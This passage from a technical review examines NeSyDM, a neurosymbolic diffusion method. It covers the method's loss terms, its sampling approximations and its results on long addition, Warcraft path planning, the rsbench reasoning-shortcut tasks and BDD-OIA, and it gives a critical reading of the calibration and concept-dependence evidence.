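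In practice, the parts of the loss have very different weights, which van Krieken and colleagues describe as critical to performance. For the digit tasks with shortcuts, they gave the output unmasking loss a weight of 1, the entropy term 1.6 and the concept unmasking loss 0.0000015, and divided the last two by the number of concepts. With these weights, the XOR total is about −0.32 for the even split and still 0 for certainty, so training now favours uncertainty. Because the concept unmasking loss has so little weight, the network must learn dependence between concepts mainly from the labels. If the network is given 0 as the first digit and the label indicates that the digits differ, the output unmasking loss pushes its prediction for the second digit towards 1.

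### Approximations in training and prediction

Drawing a concept vector that fits the label is NP-hard in general, though a compiled circuit makes it easy. Without a circuit, NeSyDM draws several complete vectors, runs the program on each and picks one at random, weighted heavily toward those that get the most parts of the label right. Each additional wrong part divides a vector's chance of being chosen by at least e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If none fits the whole label, the method trains on one that gets part of it wrong.

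The output unmasking loss also contains weighted model counts, which NeSyDM estimates by sampling. Random samples almost never get every digit of a 16-digit sum right, so a loss for the whole sum would give no gradient at first. They get any given digit right about one time in ten, so a separate term for each digit provides a gradient from the start.

The exact entropy is also intractable, so NeSyDM uses the entropy of the factorised predictions made when every concept is hidden. The conditional version first removes the vectors that do not fit the label, which requires a circuit or a complete list of vectors. The unconditional version skips this step, so it also rewards uncertainty about concepts that the label determines.

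To predict a label, NeSyDM draws several concept vectors, runs the program on each and takes a majority vote. To measure calibration error, it draws 1,000 vectors and counts how often each concept takes each value.

### Adding long numbers

Van Krieken and colleagues first tested whether the method scales by having it add two handwritten numbers with up to 15 digits each. The table shows the percentage of additions each system got completely right. A-NeSI and EXAL both assume that concepts are independent. A-NeSI trains a second network to approximate the sum over concept vectors, while EXAL uses sampled explanations of the label. DeepSoftLog and PLIA compute the sum over concept vectors exactly.

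| System | Two 4-digit numbers | Two 15-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSoftLog | 93.5 | 77.1 |
| PLIA | 91.8 | 79.0 |
| EXAL | 91.7 | 73.3 |
| A-NeSI | 92.6 | 76.8 |
| NeSyDM | 92.5 | 77.3 |

This experiment cannot support Van Krieken and colleagues' conclusion that NeSyDM's greater expressivity does not reduce performance, because the network did not use the values already revealed. They left out that connection as unnecessary because the digits in this task are independent given the images. Without it, the order of revealing makes no difference and the model is factorised. The result is still useful because it shows that the sampled, digit-by-digit loss can train a classifier on long sums.

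### Planning a path

In the second test of scale, a network assigns one of five movement costs to each square of a Warcraft map, and Dijkstra's algorithm then finds the lowest-cost route. The training data contain the route but not the costs. The largest maps have 30 by 30 squares, which allows 5⁹⁰⁰ combinations of costs. The table gives the percentage of test maps where the predicted route had as low a cost as the true one, with standard deviations over ten runs.

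| System | 12-by-12 maps | 30-by-30 maps |
|---|---|---|
| I-MLE (one continuous cost per square) | 97.2 ± 0.5 | 93.7 ± 0.6 |
| EXAL | 94.2 ± 1.7 | 80.9 ± 3.8 |
| A-NeSI | 94.6 ± 2.3 | 17.1 ± 16.3 |
| A-NeSI with reinforcement learning | 99.0 ± 1.3 | 67.6 ± 36.8 |
| NeSyDM | 99.4 ± 0.1 | 97.4 ± 1.2 |

These numbers are not comparable with the 66 per cent that the pseudo-semantic loss reached on the smaller maps, because the model trained with that loss had to generate the route itself, while NeSyDM only estimates costs and an exact algorithm then computes the route.

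Here the network does use the costs it has already revealed, and it has a clear lead on the large maps, but it is unclear whether dependence is the reason. The terrain is visible on every square, so a factorised model could represent the correct costs. NeSyDM also differs from its competitors in its square-by-square loss, its sampling and its majority vote. Testing a version of NeSyDM that ignores the revealed costs would separate the effect of dependence from the effects of these other differences, but van Krieken and colleagues do not report such a test. They also do not report how many costs the network predicted correctly, so the result provides little evidence about shortcuts.

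### Tasks with known shortcuts

The main test of uncertainty uses rsbench, a suite of tasks that Bortolotti and colleagues released in 2024 to measure concept quality. Its training labels are consistent with several groundings, and it provides annotations of the true concepts for testing. The suite includes MNIST-Half, MNIST-Even-Odd, the Kandinsky puzzles and the driving task BDD-OIA. In the digit tasks, the model trains on a few digit pairs and is then also tested on unseen pairs, as *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) describes for MNIST-Even-Odd.

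The table compares NeSyDM with DeepProbLog and with BEARS, here an ensemble of DeepProbLog models trained to disagree. All values are on a scale from 0 to 100, and lower calibration errors are better.

| Task and measure | DeepProbLog | BEARS | NeSyDM, unconditional entropy | NeSyDM, conditional entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half: label accuracy | 98.2 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Half: concept accuracy | 42.8 | 43.3 | 79.4 | 71.2 |
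| Half: calibration error | 69.4 | 36.8 | 37.9 | 4.6 |
| Half, new pairs: label accuracy | 5.8 | 6.3 | 10.9 | 28.3 |
| Half, new pairs: concept accuracy | 39.0 | 39.5 | 57.2 | 61.8 |
| Half, new pairs: calibration error | 86.7 | 37.9 | 32.8 | 11.2 |
| Even-Odd: label accuracy | 70.8 | 92.0 | 97.5 | 98.3 |
| Even-Odd: concept accuracy | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 20.3 |
| Even-Odd: calibration error | 81.0 | 28.8 | 20.9 | 2.6 |
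| Even-Odd, new pairs: label accuracy | 7.3 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Even-Odd, new pairs: concept accuracy | 7.5 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.3 |
| Even-Odd, new pairs: calibration error | 85.4 | 26.8 | 19.1 | 11.2 |

NeSyDM is far better calibrated than BEARS on both tasks when it uses the conditional entropy, but with the unconditional entropy it is no better than BEARS on the training pairs of MNIST-Half. Both versions use the same network and diffusion process, so most of the improvement on those pairs depends on the reward for uncertainty and not on the joint model alone. One of the figures for new pairs may be a copying error, because the paper prints the same calibration error and standard deviation, 11.17 ± 1.35, for both tasks.

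NeSyDM's higher concept accuracy does not mean that it identified the correct grounding. The labels of MNIST-Half fit three groundings equally well, so any preference for the correct one must come from the network, the loss or chance. On MNIST-Even-Odd, the even digits and the odd digits each allow six groundings, and in each group five of the six misread every digit. A model that picked among them at random would get about 17 per cent of the digits right. NeSyDM's 20 per cent is close to this, which fits a model that is uncertain among the groundings. NeSyDM gets almost no sums right on new pairs, because a correct sum requires reading both digits correctly. DeepProbLog gets more of these sums right, at 7.3 per cent, but it had learned the training labels poorly.

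### What the votes say about dependence

Label accuracy is not enough to tell whether the concepts in these tasks depend on each other, because a majority vote can be right even when many individual predictions are wrong. Suppose a factorised model of MNIST-Half is given a 2 and a 3 and divides its probability equally among the three groundings. It predicts 2, 3 or 4 for the first digit and, independently, 3, 2 or 1 for the second. The correct sum, 5, has a probability of only 1/3, but no other sum has more than 2/9, so the vote would almost always be right.

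A comparison of voting methods gives better evidence. Van Krieken and colleagues also predicted labels by taking the most common complete concept vector and running the program on it. In a third method, they took the most common value of each digit separately and ran the program on the combination. With the conditional entropy, the results on the training pairs were as follows:

| Voting method | MNIST-Half | MNIST-Even-Odd |
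|---|---|---|
| Most common sum | 99.1 | 98.7 |
| Sum of the most common pair | 98.9 | 97.9 |
| Sum of the most common digits | 60.2 | 25.1 |

The most common digit pair in NeSyDM's samples nearly always has the right sum. In a factorised model that divided its probability evenly, the most common pair would often have the wrong sum, because matching and mismatched pairs would be equally likely. NeSyDM has therefore learned that the digits depend on each other.

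The last row also shows that the model has not learned this perfectly, because some of the sampled pairs must have the wrong sum. If every pair had the right sum, each value of one digit would always occur with the same value of the other. The most common digits would then form the most common pair, and the last two rows would agree, apart from ties. Van Krieken and colleagues do not report how many samples have the wrong sum.

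The network's design makes such errors unavoidable if the model covers all three groundings of MNIST-Half. The network predicts a hidden digit from that digit's own image and the revealed value of the other digit, without the other image. Suppose its inputs are an image of a 2 and a revealed value of 3. If the other image shows a 3, the sum is 5 and the answer must be 2. If the other image shows a 4 that the model has read as a 3, the sum is 6 and the answer must be 3. The network cannot distinguish the two cases. The same design could not represent the even split in XOR either. A network that reads both images would not have this limit, but it would also allow more groundings, because it could read the same digit differently in different pairs.

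On MNIST-Half digit pairs not seen in training, voting on each digit separately instead of on the sum raised label accuracy from 28 to 33 per cent with the conditional entropy and from 11 to 44 per cent with the unconditional entropy. In training, a 2 appears only with a 3 or a 4, and the network can learn to rely on this pattern when reading the digits. Learning dependence between concepts can therefore hurt a model when the combinations change.

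### The driving task

On BDD-OIA, van Krieken and colleagues report F1 scores averaged over the four actions and over the 21 concepts.

| System | Action F1 | Concept F1 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 63.7 | 10.4 | 38.9 |
| BEARS | 60.8 | 19.3 | 16.0 |
| NeSyDM | 61.7 | 18.5 | 18.9 |

The figures for DeepProbLog and BEARS differ from those published in 2024 because van Krieken and colleagues found bugs in the code for both kinds of measure and recalculated the results from the original runs. The bugs probably explain the surprisingly high average calibration error of 0.58 in the BEARS paper. The recalculation lowers that figure to 0.16 and DeepProbLog's concept score from 34 to 10.

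NeSyDM predicts the actions slightly better than BEARS, but BEARS has the better concept score and the lower calibration error. Marconato and colleagues write in their overview that NeSyDM matches or improves on BEARS in calibration, which is true for the digit tasks but not for this one. They also consider NeSyDM more practical because it trains one model, which avoids having to choose an ensemble size. Both systems are much better calibrated than DeepProbLog, but their concept scores are below 20, so neither recognises most of the concepts reliably.

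### What it costs to train

A training run of NeSyDM took between one and 17 hours on a GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card from 2017, and van Krieken and colleagues estimate that repeating all their runs would take about 600 hours. The 15-digit sums needed 1,000 passes through the training data because the network learned little at first. On large maps, Dijkstra's algorithm took most of the time, as it has to run for every sampled set of costs, so the team reduced the number of samples for each gradient estimate from 16 to 4.

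Tuning the hyperparameters adds further work. Van Krieken and colleagues usually tried 30 random combinations per task, then searched again for the entropy weight on the shortcut tasks. Too high a weight slowed training considerably, and too low a weight could leave the model badly calibrated. Choosing this weight by calibration also requires some concept annotations, which the method does not otherwise need.

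The method needs either a constraint with a manageable circuit or a label that splits into parts. A single yes-or-no label that depends on hundreds of concepts does not split, so the method can handle it only if the constraint's circuit is small.

### Tests and alternatives in 2026

Two papers from 2026 include NeSyDM in their comparisons. In one, Mashkova and colleagues added NeSyDM and BEARS in turn to Moose, their system for learning concepts from ontologies. BEARS chose the right class more often, but NeSyDM was better calibrated when the ontology left several classes possible. BEARS was better calibrated on the driving task, so their ranking seems to depend on the task.

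Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf compared NeSyDM and BEARS with their own method, which averages a trained model over interchangeable concept values. They used the task that sorts the digits from 0 to 5 into three classes. With the same amount of training, NeSyDM's calibration error on the ambiguous digits was about four times that of averaging. After ten times as much training and a search for better settings, it was still up to twice as high. BEARS's error was about eight times that of averaging. In one set of 20 runs, NeSyDM failed outright twice.

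These results are more informative about training than about independence. The classes depend on one digit at a time, so a model can divide its probability evenly within each class even if it treats the digits as independent. Averaging also has the advantage of information that NeSyDM lacks, since someone must specify in advance which values are interchangeable. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf also helped develop Moose, so independent tests of NeSyDM are still scarce.

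The neural versions of Markov logic that Marra and colleagues list, such as NeuPSL and Relational Neural Machines, are older joint models. A related loss, E-PLL, can also learn the dependencies between concepts from data, as a graphical model that scores pairs of concepts. In XOR, one table of scores for the two digits can represent an even split. With three digits, pairwise scores cannot represent an even split over the vectors that give one label, because under that split any two digits look independent and only all three together determine the label.
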